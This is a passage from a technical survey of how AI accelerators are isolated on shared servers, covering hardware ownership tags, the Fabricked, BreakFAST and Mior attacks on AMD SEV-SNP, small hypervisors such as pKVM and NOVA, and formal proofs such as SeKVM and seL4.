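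### What leaves the trusted computing base and what enters

The tenant's trusted computing base no longer includes the host's operating system, the hypervisor, or the administrators who control them. The table shows what the confidentiality of a tenant's data depends on in each arrangement.

| Part | Ordinary cloud | Confidential, encrypted copies | Confidential, direct attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
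| Host operating system and hypervisor | Trusted | Not trusted | Not trusted |
| The processor's security firmware | Little or no role | Trusted | Trusted, with device management added |
| PCIe switches and cables | Trusted | Not trusted | Not trusted if IDE works |
| IDE hardware in the root port and the device | Not used | Not needed | Trusted |
| Accelerator hardware and firmware | Trusted, usually with all of the virtual machine's memory | Trusted with the data sent to it | Trusted with all the private memory mapped for it |
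| Accelerator driver in the virtual machine | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
| Attestation keys, services and reference values | Not used | Trusted | Trusted |

A tenant in an ordinary cloud already relies on the accelerator's firmware. With attestation, the tenant can also check which version is running. NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and they sign their attestation reports with a key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture.

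Removing the host software adds the attestation chain to the trusted computing base. NVIDIA runs a service that compares the GPU's report and the processor's measurements with known good values. A tenant who uses it depends on NVIDIA to protect its keys, publish correct values and run the service honestly. A tenant who checks the GPU with local software no longer depends on the service, but still depends on the keys and values. The tenant also depends on the processor's manufacturer. *Mior* showed that an attacker who subverts AMD's security processor can forge its reports.

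Tenants can also skip attestation. In NVIDIA's full confidential mode, the driver fails safe by refusing work until someone sets a "ready" flag, but a user can set the flag by hand without attesting anything.

Taking out the host software removes much more code from the trusted computing base than it adds. Sridhara and colleagues still count about 26 million lines for a realm with a GPU. Most of that is the guest's own kernel, which *Making the remaining trusted code smaller and proving it correct* discusses. The tenant chooses that kernel. An error in the monitor, the TDX module or the security processor is more serious than one in the guest kernel, because it can expose every confidential virtual machine on the server at once.

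Direct attachment also gives a compromised accelerator access to more of the tenant's data. The GPU can reach whatever private memory the tables allow, which is all of it in ACAI's faster variant, whereas with encrypted copies it receives only the data that the virtual machine sends. The virtual machine can limit this access by mapping only the buffers in use or by managing a first stage of translation itself, but both take time.

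Encrypted copies therefore suit a model that fits in GPU memory, because the weights cross the link only once and the prompts and answers that follow are small. If a model keeps part of its data in host memory, the copying and encryption continue for as long as it runs, and direct attachment may be worth the extra trust the tenant must place in the GPU.

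## Adding hardware ownership tags as a second check

A single wrong entry in the IOMMU's tables can expose a tenant's page to another tenant's accelerator. An ownership tag is a second record, stored separately from those tables, of who may use a piece of memory or who sent a request. After the IOMMU translates an address, the hardware checks the result against the tag and blocks the access if they conflict, so a single wrong entry no longer exposes the page.

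### One wrong entry, with and without the second check

Suppose physical page 700 belongs to tenant A and page 900 belongs to tenant B. The hypervisor should map page 700 for A's accelerator, but a bug makes it put 900 in the table entry. The entry is valid and permits writes, so when the accelerator writes to its buffer, the IOMMU translates the address to page 900 and logs no fault. The write overwrites B's data.

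The hardware also checks the ownership tag for page 900 before the write reaches memory. The tag lists B as the owner, but the request came from A's device, so the hardware refuses the write. A's accelerator then stops working, which prompts someone to look for the bug.

Ownership tags can separate two tenants only if the tenants' pages carry different tags. Arm's tag records which of four security worlds a page belongs to, and all confidential virtual machines share one world. AMD's tag identifies each confidential virtual machine, but the memory of every ordinary virtual machine is tagged as the hypervisor's. The effect of the same IOMMU or SMMU misconfiguration therefore depends on what kind of virtual machine each tenant rents.

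| Tag on page 900 | Both tenants in ordinary virtual machines | A ordinary, B confidential | Both confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Write succeeds | Write succeeds | Write succeeds |
| Security world (Arm) | Write succeeds | Refused | Write succeeds if A's device may use confidential memory |
| Individual owner (AMD) | Write succeeds | Refused | Refused |

Two tenants in ordinary virtual machines gain nothing from either tag. They still depend on the hypervisor writing every entry correctly.

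### Arm's granule protection table

Arm records ownership in a granule protection table, which assigns each granule (a block of 4, 16 or 64 KB) to a world: Non-secure for ordinary software, Secure for protected services, Realm for confidential virtual machines, or Root for the monitor. In a supplement to the SMMU specification, Arm (2021) requires the SMMU to apply the same checks to devices that the processor applies to its own programs.

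The SMMU checks ownership tags for the final address of each request and for its own reads of the stream table and page tables, so a hypervisor cannot make it read a realm's memory as a page table. It also checks the tags for requests that a device marks as already translated under ATS, even if software has turned off the SMMU's ordinary check on such requests. A compromised network card could still use a forged address to reach memory, but not memory in a world closed to it. Neither the tag check nor the SMMU's other checks cover traffic that a switch delivers directly between two devices. Some hardware, such as a debug port, has no stream ID, and the chip's designer decides whether the SMMU checks its requests.

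Only software in the Root world can move the table or turn the check on and off. At reset, the SMMU blocks all accesses, but the granule check is off. The monitor has to fill in the table and turn on the check before it opens access. If it never opens access, no device works, which is fail-safe. If it opens access without turning on the check, the devices work, but without the second check.

When a device attempts a forbidden access, the SMMU stores the details in a register that only Root software can see, not in the event queue that the operating system reads. It keeps one record until that software clears it. Operators therefore need firmware that passes the record on to learn that the second check has caught something. The SMMU can also cache the table's contents, so when a granule changes owner, the monitor has to flush the old result, just as the kernel has to flush old translations.

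The check uses only the address and the world, so it cannot distinguish one realm from another. This did not matter under the original supplement, because no device belonged to the Realm world. Once Arm's device assignment extension lets accelerators use realm memory, a wrong translation table entry could send one realm's accelerator to another realm's page, and the access would still pass the check. Preventing this depends mainly on the RMM setting up the SMMU's tables correctly. CAGE, the research design described in the previous section, adds a hardware check by giving the SMMU a different protection table for each realm. Arm's table of the physical pages each device may use also distinguishes between tenants, but the SMMU applies it only to requests marked as already translated, so it does not catch mistakes in the ordinary translation tables.

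### Owners on AMD and private memory on Intel

AMD's reverse map table records who owns each 4 KB page and, for a confidential virtual machine, the guest address where the page belongs. Recording the address stops the hypervisor from swapping two pages of the same guest. *BREAKFAST*, a 2026 paper by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde on an attack covered below, explains that AMD's security processor gives the IOMMU the table's location. The IOMMU then blocks every device access to memory that the hypervisor does not own. SEV-TIO makes an exception for a device that the guest has accepted.

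If an honest hypervisor makes a mistake, this table is a second check. Against a hostile hypervisor, it is the only one.

A blank entry in AMD's table means that the hypervisor owns the page. This is convenient at start-up, when no confidential virtual machine exists yet, but it also makes the table permissive wherever nobody has filled it in. A blank entry in Arm's table permits no access.

Intel TDX splits memory checks between software and hardware. The TDX module consults its table of page owners when the hypervisor requests a change. The hardware keeps only one bit for each 64-byte line of memory, which shows whether the line is private. A read from outside the protected mode gets no private data. A write from outside can still damage the line, but it clears the bit, so the confidential virtual machine gets an error when it next reads the line. One bit cannot identify a tenant, so Intel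 relies on the module's table and a separate encryption key for each virtual machine to keep tenants apart.

### Labels on requests in RISC-V

RISC-V's IOPMP (input/output physical memory protection) is a checker that the chip's designer places between devices and memory. It relies on a label in each request instead of a label on the memory. The label is a number that identifies the request's source, and the checker lists which sources may read or write each address range. It refuses any request that matches no rule.

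A range can be as small as a few bytes, but the list has far fewer entries than a server has pages. An IOPMP therefore works better for dividing memory into a few large blocks, such as one per tenant, than for handling pages scattered across the machine. Designers may let the IOPMP start switched off, but once software turns it on, it stays on until the next reset. Software can also lock the rules until the next reset.

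Schemes such as WorldGuard for RISC-V tag every request with a small number called a world identifier, and checkers in front of memory hold the permissions for each world. With 32 worlds, a designer could give each of a few tenants a separate number, but a busy cloud server would run out of numbers. Tenants who share a number are as exposed to each other as two realms are under Arm's table.

Both schemes depend on the hardware attaching the right label. If an accelerator serves several tenants and chooses the label itself, its firmware becomes part of the trusted computing base for the second check as well as the first.

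### Capabilities

A capability is a pointer that includes its own permission. CHERI, a processor extension built on this idea, stores bounds and allowed operations in each pointer, and a hidden bit marks the pointer as genuine. Software can narrow a capability but cannot widen it or create one from an ordinary number. Holding the capability proves permission, so the hardware does not have to look up an owner.

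*CAPIO* (Doku, Laughton and colleagues, 2025) uses CHERI to protect device registers, the addresses through which a program controls a device. Registers that are safe to share often lie on the same 4 KB page as registers that control DMA, and ordinary page tables can only expose the whole page or none of it. CAPIO's kernel maps the page but gives the program capabilities for selected registers only. The researchers tested it with an Intel network card on Morello, Arm's prototype CHERI board. A program that tried to reach a forbidden register from a permitted one on the same page got a hardware fault.

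CAPIO acts one step before DMA. The card reads the physical addresses for its transfers from small records called descriptors, and the kernel keeps the address fields out of the program's reach, so the program cannot direct the card to other memory. However, CAPIO does not limit what the card itself sends, and Doku and colleagues assume that the card behaves correctly. CAPIO would not stop a compromised accelerator, so it complements an IOMMU but cannot replace one.

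The permissions also depend on the kernel having a correct list of what to share. Doku and colleagues want to prevent a program from resetting the device, but their example list lets the program write to the card's main control register, which contains the reset bit on Intel cards of this family.

Limiting DMA itself requires a checker between the accelerator and memory. In CHERI-based accelerator designs, trusted software gives the checker a capability for each buffer, and the checker refuses any request outside those buffers. Byte-level bounds would also solve the problem of small buffers on shared pages, which DMAAUTH's bus unit solves in a different way. These are research designs, so an operator cannot yet buy this protection for a data-centre accelerator.

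| Design | What the tag identifies | Smallest unit | Who can write it | What happens when it is unset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm granule protection table | A security world | 4 KB | The monitor | Refuses, but the check is off until the monitor turns it on |
| AMD reverse map table | The page's owner and its guest address | 4 KB | The security processor, and the processor's hardware on request | Treats the page as the hypervisor's |
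| Intel TDX | Private or not private in hardware, the owner in the module's table | 64 bytes in hardware, 4 KB in the table | The TDX module and the memory hardware | Treats the memory as not private |
| RISC-V IOPMP | The source of the request | A few bytes | Trusted firmware | Refuses if the checker is on |
| World identifiers | The world of the request | Depends on the checker | Trusted firmware | Depends on the chip |
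| CAPIO | A range of device registers | 1 byte | The kernel | Refuses |

### What the tags cost

Tags use memory in proportion to the detail they record. These figures are for a server with 2 TB of memory, like the one in the section on IOMMU modes.

| Record | Space per unit | Total for 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, 64 KB granules | 4 bits per granule | 16 MB |
| Arm, 4 KB granules | 4 bits per granule | 256 MB |
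| AMD reverse map table | 16 bytes per 4 KB page | 8 GB |
| Intel TDX module's table | About 16 bytes per 4 KB page | About 8 GB |
| CHERI's hidden bits | 1 bit per 16 bytes | 16 GB |

AMD's table is 32 times as large as Arm's at the same page size, largely because it records an individual owner and a guest address. It still takes up only 0.4% of the server's memory.

The extra lookups also take time. An access with nested translation can require 24 table reads, and Arm's SMMU checks each of those reads as well as the final access, making 25 checks. The granule protection table has up to two levels, so each check can take two reads, and an access that misses every cache could need up to 50 more reads. The SMMU avoids most of them by caching results. If a whole region belongs to one world, a single top-level entry, which covers at least 1 GB, can also complete a check in one read. No measured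 slowdown for AI accelerators is available, and chip makers rarely publish the area that these checkers occupy.

Doku and colleagues found that CAPIO cut the round-trip time of small network packets by up to 46% compared with going through the kernel, and cut latency in a TCP application by up to 19%. The gain comes from bypassing the kernel. The capability checks add less latency than the bypass saves, but the measurements do not separate out how much they add.

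### Fabricked and the lock that nobody checked

Three attacks from ETH Zurich, published in 2026, defeated AMD's ownership check by exploiting the settings of the Infinity Fabric, the interconnect that carries requests between AMD's processor cores, memory and devices. None of them relied on an error in the comparison itself.

The Infinity Fabric has routing rules that determine whether an address leads to main memory or to a device. At start-up, AMD's security processor sets the rules for main memory, and the boot firmware sets those for devices. The boot firmware is then supposed to have the rules locked. The whole protection depended on this step, but AMD had left it to the boot firmware, which SEV-SNP treats as untrusted because a dishonest operator can replace it.

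Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, identify two root causes:

- The security processor did not verify that the boot firmware had locked the routing rules.
- The interconnect applied the rules for devices to the security processor's memory writes before the rules for main memory. Processor cores do not have this problem, because their requests for main memory follow the memory rules even if a device rule overlaps.

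Together, these let malicious firmware divert the writes that the security processor uses to fill in the reverse map table. The table kept its initial zeros, but start-up finished as if nothing were wrong. The hypervisor could then change entries that it should not have been able to change. In the researchers' tests, it gained access to a confidential virtual machine's memory and made a modified machine produce the attestation report of a genuine one, and the tenant had no way to notice.

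The security processor had built a map of the machine's memory, then confirmed that the table lay in main memory and that no device region overlapped it. These checks were ineffective because the map no longer matched the routing.

Schlüter and colleagues propose a defence for each root cause. The security processor should check the lock or set it itself, then rebuild its memory map, because the rules may have changed since it built the first one. The hardware should also route the security processor's memory requests according to the memory rules, as it does for the processor cores. The researchers could not tell whether this routing change would need a new chip.

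The team told AMD about the flaw in August 2025. AMD published *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), security bulletin AMD-SB-3034, on 14 April 2026, after most of the fixes had gone to server makers. The bulletin attributes the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, to "a missing lock verification" in the security processor's firmware and mentions no change to the order of the routing rules.

| EPYC series | Firmware package with the fix | Release date |
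|---|---|---|
| 9005 | TurinPI 1.0.0.8 | 26 November 2025 |
| 7003 | MilanPI 1.0.0.J | 2 December 2025 |
| 8004 and 9004 | GenoaPI 1.0.0.H | 15 December 2025 |
| Embedded 7003 | EmbMilanPI-SP3 1.0.0.D | 2 January 2026 |
| Embedded 8004 and 9004 | EmbGenoaPI-SP5 1.0.0.D | 2 February 2026 |
| Embedded 9005 | Not yet named in the bulletin | Planned for April 2026 |

The bulletin's description mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but its list of fixes includes the 7003, 8004 and 9004 series, which use older designs. Owners of those servers should go by the list. AMD rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10, counting only harm to the guest's integrity, although the researchers also read the guest's memory.

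The bulletin lists, for each series, the minimum firmware version that a tenant can require in an attestation report. Fabricked forged the measurement of the virtual machine, not the firmware version, so requiring the minimum version should still exclude a server without the fix.

### BreakFAST and Mior

BreakFAST left the reverse map table intact and stopped the IOMMU from using it. Any device under the hypervisor's control could then read and write confidential memory by DMA. The attacker needed control of the hypervisor but did not have to modify the boot firmware.

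It was a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker tricks a more privileged component into misusing its rights. The hypervisor can ask the security processor to perform certain operations on memory. Giersfeld and colleagues identify three root causes:

- The security processor used its highest privilege for these requests, even though ordinary memory operations did not need it.
- The hypervisor could move the addresses of components on the chip so that they overlapped with main memory.
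- The interconnect then sent the security processor's writes to those components, although the requests indicated main memory.

The researchers propose that the security processor use lower privileges for such requests and lock the components' addresses before any untrusted code runs, and that the interconnect route requests to their stated destination. The lock has to cover undocumented components too. They could not test any of these defences, which only AMD can implement.

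*BreakFAST*, a summary on the XCA team's website for interconnect corruption attacks, confirms the flaw on the EPYC 9334 (Zen 4) and 9135 (Zen 5). AMD (2026) assigned CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972, and attributes the second to "missing lock bit protection". It rates that flaw 8.5 out of 10 and warns that an attacker might run code on the security processor. Owners get the fixes through platform firmware from their server's manufacturer.

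Mior again targeted the table's initialisation, this time using a device that answered the security processor in place of main memory. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team used a graphics card because it believes the security processor reads back the values it has written to check them. The card could return the expected values while part of the real table stayed blank, including the entry that protects the table itself.

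The attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts on an EPYC 9135. It requires control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, plus a PCIe device, which every AI server has. Ciphertext hiding, an option that stops the hypervisor from reading guest memory even in encrypted form, did not prevent the attack. The researchers think Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips may be affected but did not test them. AMD's list of fixes includes security firmware dated 12 August 2026 and platform firmware for server makers planned for December.

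| Attack | What the attacker must control | What happened to the ownership check | Safeguard that was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | The table was never properly initialised | Verification of the routing lock |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | The IOMMU stopped consulting the table | A lock on the addresses of on-chip components |
| Mior | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a PCIe device | Part of the table stayed blank | A check of the table that a device could not answer |

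The Hacker News reports that Mior is unrelated to Fabricked and to its fix. The same group had already corrupted the table during start-up with RMPocalypse in 2025, and XCA describes another attack, Staleus, that misconfigures a bridge in the same interconnect. This many separate flaws in one area suggest a weakness in the design, and each fix blocks only one route of attack. XCA traces the problem to AMD having designed the Infinity Fabric for machines whose boot firmware and hypervisor were trusted. SEV-SNP later treated both as untrusted but still allowed them to configure the fabric.

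It is unclear whether Intel and Arm have similar flaws. Intel's design also treats the boot firmware as untrusted, but it uses signed modules and processor microcode to check the platform's settings. Google's Project Zero found no weakness there, though it complained that the lack of specifications and source code made the evaluation difficult. Arm's plans call for a signed boot chain, but the ETH Zurich team had no Arm hardware with confidential computing to test. The team chose AMD partly because it publishes more of its firmware than Intel does, so the number of known flaws is a poor measure of which design is safer.

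### What makes a second check independent

A second check is worth having if it still works when a mistake or attack defeats the IOMMU's tables. The AMD attacks suggest three conditions for this.

Whoever writes the IOMMU's tables must not be able to write the tags, even indirectly. On AMD systems, the hypervisor could not write the reverse map table directly, but the boot firmware could divert the writes that filled it in, and in BreakFAST the hypervisor got the security processor to write on its behalf. Anyone who can reconfigure the path to the tags, or give orders to the component that writes them, is therefore a possible writer. The switch that turns the tag check on needs the same protection. If one unit performs both the IOMMU check and the tag check, an attacker who controls its settings can disable both.

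Hardware should deny access to a page that has no ownership tag. In AMD's table, if the write that tags a page never arrives, the page stays open to the hypervisor. If the default had been to deny access, a diverted write would more likely have stopped the server than exposed a tenant. Arm's blank entries deny access, and its SMMU blocks every device at reset, but that helps only if the monitor turns on the ownership check before it opens access.

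Before the trusted component relies on any settings, it must confirm for itself that they are locked and can no longer change. It must then repeat any calculation it based on the earlier settings. Mior shows that reading a value back is not enough if the attacker controls the route the answer takes, so the trusted component also needs a way to check that route without using it.

Meeting these conditions is difficult on a large chip. XCA argues that the Infinity Fabric's configuration, spread over dozens of components, is too complex to test exhaustively or verify formally at scale. Locking the configuration makes the task smaller, because the security processor then needs to check one fixed configuration instead of every change that untrusted software might make later.

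The negative test in *Checking that the isolation is in force* does not test the ownership tag, because the IOMMU blocks access to the unmapped page first. To test the tag, an authorised tester on an isolated machine has to deliberately map a page that the tag should stop the test device from accessing, then have the device write to it. If the write succeeds, the machine has only one working check. The tester should repeat this after every firmware update and include a page that belongs to another tenant in the same security world, because a tag that records only the world cannot separate tenants within it.

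## Making the remaining trusted code smaller and proving it correct

A second check limits the damage from an error in trusted code. The other approach is to have fewer errors, either by trusting less code or by proving the code correct. These two methods go together because engineers have so far proved only small programs correct.

### Three ways to measure a trusted computing base

The usual measure of trusted code is its number of lines, since longer programs contain more errors. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines. At that rate, 20 million lines of Linux would contain 20,000 to 60,000 bugs, and a hypervisor of 10,000 lines would contain 10 to 30. The Linux figure overstates the danger to any one server, which runs only a fraction of Linux's drivers, but the gap is still very large.

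A second measure is the number of components that can change the IOMMU's tables. In an ordinary kernel, nearly every component can, because even a network driver runs with the same privileges as the IOMMU code and could overwrite the tables. The third is the size of the attack surface, which is the set of requests that untrusted software can send to the trusted code. An error that no request can trigger is much less urgent than one that any tenant can trigger.

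These measures give different results for Android's protected KVM (pKVM). KVM is the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, and pKVM adds a small hypervisor that protects some of those machines from the rest of Linux. Android's *Security* puts the hypervisor at roughly 10 thousand lines, against 20 million for Linux, so by the first measure the trusted code shrinks by a factor of 2,000.

Android's *AVF architecture* explains that IOMMU drivers can be vendor modules that run with the hypervisor's privileges. A phone's hypervisor may therefore include code from several suppliers, all of which can change the translation tables.

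The interface between Linux and the hypervisor grew as Google developed its SMMU driver for pKVM. Early versions gave Linux custom calls for requesting changes, which required a separate driver on the Linux side. Saleh (2025) explains in the notes to version 4 that reviewers considered this too complicated to maintain. The hypervisor now emulates a real SMMU, so Linux can keep most of its ordinary driver, but the hypervisor has to interpret registers, commands and table entries written by a kernel that may be hostile.

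### Moving the IOMMU into a small hypervisor

Version 7 of this work, which Saleh (2026) posted in July as *SMMUv3 driver for pKVM*, shows how a small hypervisor can take the SMMU away from a large kernel:

1. During start-up, while pKVM still trusts Linux, the hypervisor takes over the SMMU's registers and sets the abort bit to block devices until translation is on.
2. Linux's driver continues to write to the registers as usual. The processor intercepts each write and passes control to the hypervisor.
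3. The hypervisor copies Linux's commands into a queue of its own, checks them and passes the acceptable ones to the SMMU.
4. When Linux configures a device, the hypervisor copies the settings into the real stream table and adds a second stage of translation that Linux cannot change.
5. The second stage mirrors the processor's table for Linux. If a page passes to a protected virtual machine, the hypervisor updates the devices' table as well as the processor's.

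The hypervisor supports only the parts of the SMMU that Linux's driver uses. It stops the whole machine on most unexpected commands, which is acceptable because pKVM does not promise availability. According to Android's *Implement a pKVM vendor module*, no protected virtual machine can start if a vendor module fails to load.

Small code is easier to review, but it can still contain bugs. The main file on the hypervisor's side has 1,326 lines and the whole series adds 2,679, but version 6 still introduced a problem with stale cached translations that version 7 had to fix. Saleh also ran an automated code reviewer, Sashiko, which found real problems but reported many serious ones that he believes are false alarms.

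Several limits would matter on an AI server:

- The driver finds SMMUs through device trees, a format common on phones and small boards. It does not yet read the ACPI tables that most Arm servers use.
- The hypervisor hides ATS from Linux, so network cards cannot use it to get a direct path to GPU memory.
- The second stage maps memory one page at a time. With 4 KB pages, a server with 2 TB of memory would need about 4 GB for this table, compared with about 8 MB if it could use 2 MB pages.
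- The second stage mirrors what Linux may access, so it protects virtual machines from Linux's devices. It does not separate those devices from each other, and it does not by itself give a protected virtual machine its own accelerator.

Sharing one page table between the processor and the SMMU would save the 4 GB, but *Exploring KVM and SMMUv3 Stage-2 Page Table Sharing for arm64 pKVM* (Saleh, 2026) describes this as an unresolved question for an October 2026 conference. Unlike a processor, most devices cannot wait while software restores a missing page, so, as a reviewer of version 6 pointed out, everything a device uses must stay mapped.

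NOVA, an open-source hypervisor from the company BlueRock, was small from the start and is not derived from Linux. In June 2026, BlueRock announced that NOVA supports AMD's IOMMU. NOVA can limit each device to chosen pages, abort any other access and optionally record it, according to Help Net Security's *NOVA microhypervisor brings AMD DMA isolation to shared AI infrastructure*. The protection is on by default. BlueRock promotes NOVA for shared AI infrastructure, but the project is still experimental.

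NOVA's lead developer described the equivalent code for Arm in a talk earlier that year, *Making the NOVA Microhypervisor fit for thousands of Devices and Interrupts* (Steinberg, 2026). A stream table entry has 512 bits, too many for the processor to change in one step. If the SMMU read a half-written entry, it could combine one tenant's settings with another's page tables. NOVA therefore fills in the entry while it is still marked invalid and sets the valid bit last. To remove a device, it clears the valid bit, flushes the SMMU's caches and only then erases the settings. If two processor cores try to change the same entry at the same time, one core's request fails.

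NOVA also requires a program to hold a capability with the right permission before it can assign a device to a set of DMA tables. This keeps the interface narrow even on a large machine, such as the Intel server with 10 IOMMUs and 451 PCIe devices in Steinberg's talk.

Control of the tables can also move into Arm's monitor, as in ACAI and CAGE. The monitor is already part of the trusted computing base, so this adds code but no new component.

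### Fixing the mappings at start-up

Much of the difficult code exists because mappings change. If the boot software sets up every mapping once and then locks the tables, no code has to check later requests or decide when to flush a cached translation. The lock must cover the tables, the registers that point to them, and the switch that turns translation off. Hardware can enforce the lock, or a small hypervisor can reject every change.

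Suppose a server with 2 TB of memory gives each of its eight accelerators a fixed pool of 64 GB. The pools take up 512 GB, a quarter of the memory. With 2 MB pages, each pool needs 32,768 table entries, or 262,144 for all eight. A short program can compare every entry with the intended owner before the lock closes, and the result stays valid until the next restart, as long as the lock holds and the hardware works.

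Locking the mappings makes memory allocation less flexible. A language model that keeps part of its data in host memory may outgrow its pool while memory elsewhere sits unused, and the operator cannot move the boundary without a restart. Software also has to place its buffers inside the pool or copy data into it. If an accelerator's mapping is wrong, it stays wrong for as long as the server runs.

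LionsOS, an operating system built on the seL4 kernel, applies the same principle to whole systems. Its designers define every component and permitted connection when they configure the system. Heiser reports that the LionsOS driver for one Ethernet controller has 569 lines, while Linux's has 4,775. LionsOS is for embedded systems such as payment terminals, whose needs rarely change. This approach is much harder to use on a cloud server that receives new tenants and models every day.

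### Replacing translation with a range check

If each device has one continuous block of memory, the hardware does not need page tables at all. It can store the block's start and end, and allow a request only if

start ≤ address and address + length ≤ end.

The hardware must also reject a request if adding its length to its address overflows the adder, because the sum could wrap around to a small number and pass the second comparison. Checking that the blocks for eight accelerators do not overlap takes 28 comparisons, one for each pair.

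RISC-V's IOPMP works roughly this way, using a list of address ranges. Android's hypervisor has supported a related unit, the S2MPU, since at least Android 13 (*Android Virtualization Framework*, Linux Plumbers Conference, 2022). The S2MPU checks whether a device may access a page but leaves the address unchanged.

Virtual machines make this harder. A guest expects its memory to begin at an address of its own, but without translation the device needs physical addresses. One solution is to make the guest's memory addresses the same as the physical ones, which QNX, a maker of embedded operating systems, calls unity mapping. *DMA device containment (smmuman)* warns against using it in production because it gives up the memory abstraction that virtual machines rely on. QNX's hypervisor will also start a unity-mapped guest when the SMMU manager is not running. It reports the problem but leaves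 the device unconfined.

Finding one large free block also becomes difficult as tenants come and go, so on a busy server a range check may work best as a simple outer limit around an ordinary IOMMU.

### What a proof of isolation states

A formal proof starts with a model of the hardware and a specification, which describes precisely what the program should do. Software called a proof assistant then checks every step of the argument. The proof covers every sequence of operations the model allows, whereas tests cover only the cases somebody tried.

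For devices, the central property is that every physical page reachable by a device belongs to that device's owner. In symbols, for every device *d* and every physical page *p*:

*p* ∈ Reach(*d*) ⇒ owner(*p*) = owner(*d*)

Reach(*d*) is the set of pages that device *d* can access, including through translations still in a cache. Real systems add an exception for pages that an owner has chosen to share.

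The proof shows that the property holds after start-up and that no operation can break it. The property therefore holds after any number of operations, whatever the untrusted software requests.

*Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows why the definition must include the cache. It tracks who could reach a page through the tables or the cache while the page moves from the host to a virtual machine. The example uses the processor's translation cache, but the same reasoning applies to an IOTLB.

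| Stage | Correct order | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | Host | Host |
| First operation | Unmap: host, through the cache | Flush: host, because the cache can fill again |
| Second operation | Flush: nobody | Unmap: host, through the cache |
| Map for the virtual machine | Virtual machine | Host and virtual machine |

Both orders use the same three operations and leave identical page tables. A check that read only the final tables would miss the error, but the proof fails for the incorrect order because two parties can briefly access the page.

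### What researchers have proved

Li and colleagues applied this method to SeKVM, their modified version of KVM for Arm. They divided KVM into a small trusted core and a large untrusted part that includes Linux. Only the core can change the SMMU's tables. Before giving a virtual machine a page chosen by the untrusted part, the core checks that the page is not mapped for any device assigned to the host or to another virtual machine.

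Reid notes in *A secure and formally verified Linux KVM hypervisor* that the core has 3,800 lines, plus a separately verified encryption library. The specifications and proofs total 32,700 lines and took two person-years. The proofs show that the core matches its specification and protects the confidentiality and integrity of virtual machines' data, even if an attacker controls Linux and the devices.

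Verifying SeKVM in layers kept the effort manageable. Heiser explains that verification effort grows with the square of a specification's size, so a specification of 1,000 units would take about a million units of effort, but ten independent parts of 100 units would take only 100,000 in total. He calls this saving very optimistic because dividing a program adds interfaces, and seL4's functions depend on each other too much to benefit. Li and colleagues designed SeKVM's core to be verified in layers, with 34 layer specifications. After proving that the lower layers handle page tables and caches correctly, they could treat each set of tables as a simple list in the proofs for the higher layers.

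Their hardware model is unusually detailed, with several processor cores, multi-level page tables, data caches, and the SMMU's tables and translation cache. But it assumes memory operations happen in program order, which Arm processors do not guarantee. The team argued that the core's locks prevent this from mattering. *Formal Verification of a Multiprocessor Hypervisor on Arm Relaxed Memory Hardware* (Tao, Yao and colleagues, 2021) addressed the issue.

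An earlier thesis, *Secure System Virtualization* (Nemati, 2017), shows that isolation can fail despite a proof if the proof's hardware model is too simple. It collects four papers on isolating software on single-core Arm processors. One proves that a small hypervisor keeps Linux out of protected memory, with guarantees that extend to the machine code. Another describes an attack through the data cache that breaks isolation in systems whose proofs assumed there was no cache. Those proofs are still logically valid, but their model omits hardware that the real machines have. The thesis also proposes countermeasures and a way to include caches in the proofs. It covers the processor's memory, so it does not establish that any SMMU table is correct.

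The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, and its proofs are the best known of any operating system kernel. The first proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,500 lines of code. In 2026, the project completed a proof of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm. But seL4's *Verified Configurations* states that no verified version accounts for address translation by an SMMU or IOMMU.

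seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* is equally direct about DMA. The proofs assume that devices capable of DMA are absent or do not misbehave, for example by overwriting the kernel. If such a device is present, its driver has to be verified too, which would be a huge task for a data-centre GPU. In practice, a designer can run the driver in a virtual machine and confine the device with an IOMMU, as LionsOS does, but the IOMMU's configuration then lies outside the proof.

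In 2022, a team from Columbia University and Arm proved an early prototype of Arm's realm firmware correct. Realms could not yet have their own devices, so the proof does not cover the SMMU tables that the RMM now manages for them.

| Work | What the proof covers | Hardware model | Tables for devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeKVM | The core's code and the protection of virtual machines' data | Several cores, caches and an SMMU, with memory operations in program order | Covered |
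| Arm's realm firmware | An early prototype | Several cores | Not covered for realms' own devices |
| Nemati's thesis | Separation of software on the processor | One Arm core, with data caches in the later work | Not covered |
| seL4 | The kernel's code, and security properties on some processors | One core, with cache management assumed correct | Not covered |
| NOVA | Mainly code that is the same on every processor | Memory management hardware is the next step | Not covered yet |

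SeKVM is therefore the strongest result here for accelerator isolation, but its proofs cover versions built on Linux 4.18 and 5.4, from 2018 and 2019. None of this work proves that the 2026 drivers for pKVM or for AMD's IOMMU in NOVA are correct. In 2025, pKVM received SESIP Level 5 certification, the top level of a scheme in which specialists evaluate a product's security. The certification is useful evidence, but it does not prove that pKVM has no exploitable vulnerabilities.

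### Failures outside the proofs

Heiser writes that verification takes seL4 out of the trusted computing base. Under the definition used here, the kernel stays in, because isolation would still fail if it did. The proof gives a much better reason to trust it, as long as its assumptions hold. On an AI server, several of them are hard to guarantee:

- **Undocumented registers.** A model includes only the hardware features its authors know about. If an unknown register can turn the SMMU off, the proof cannot rule out that somebody will use it.
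- **Wrong firmware tables.** The trusted code has to learn which IOMMU controls which device, and QNX notes that this information may come from ACPI tables or board-specific code. Even a proven hypervisor cannot make up for a missing entry.
- **Interconnect routing.** SeKVM's model assumes that a write to main memory arrives there. Fabricked broke that assumption on AMD's hardware, and a proof of the page tables would not have detected it.
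- **Power management.** Saleh's documentation for pKVM trusts the firmware not to let Linux bypass the SMMU, for instance by resetting its power. The firmware has to restore the SMMU's settings afterwards.
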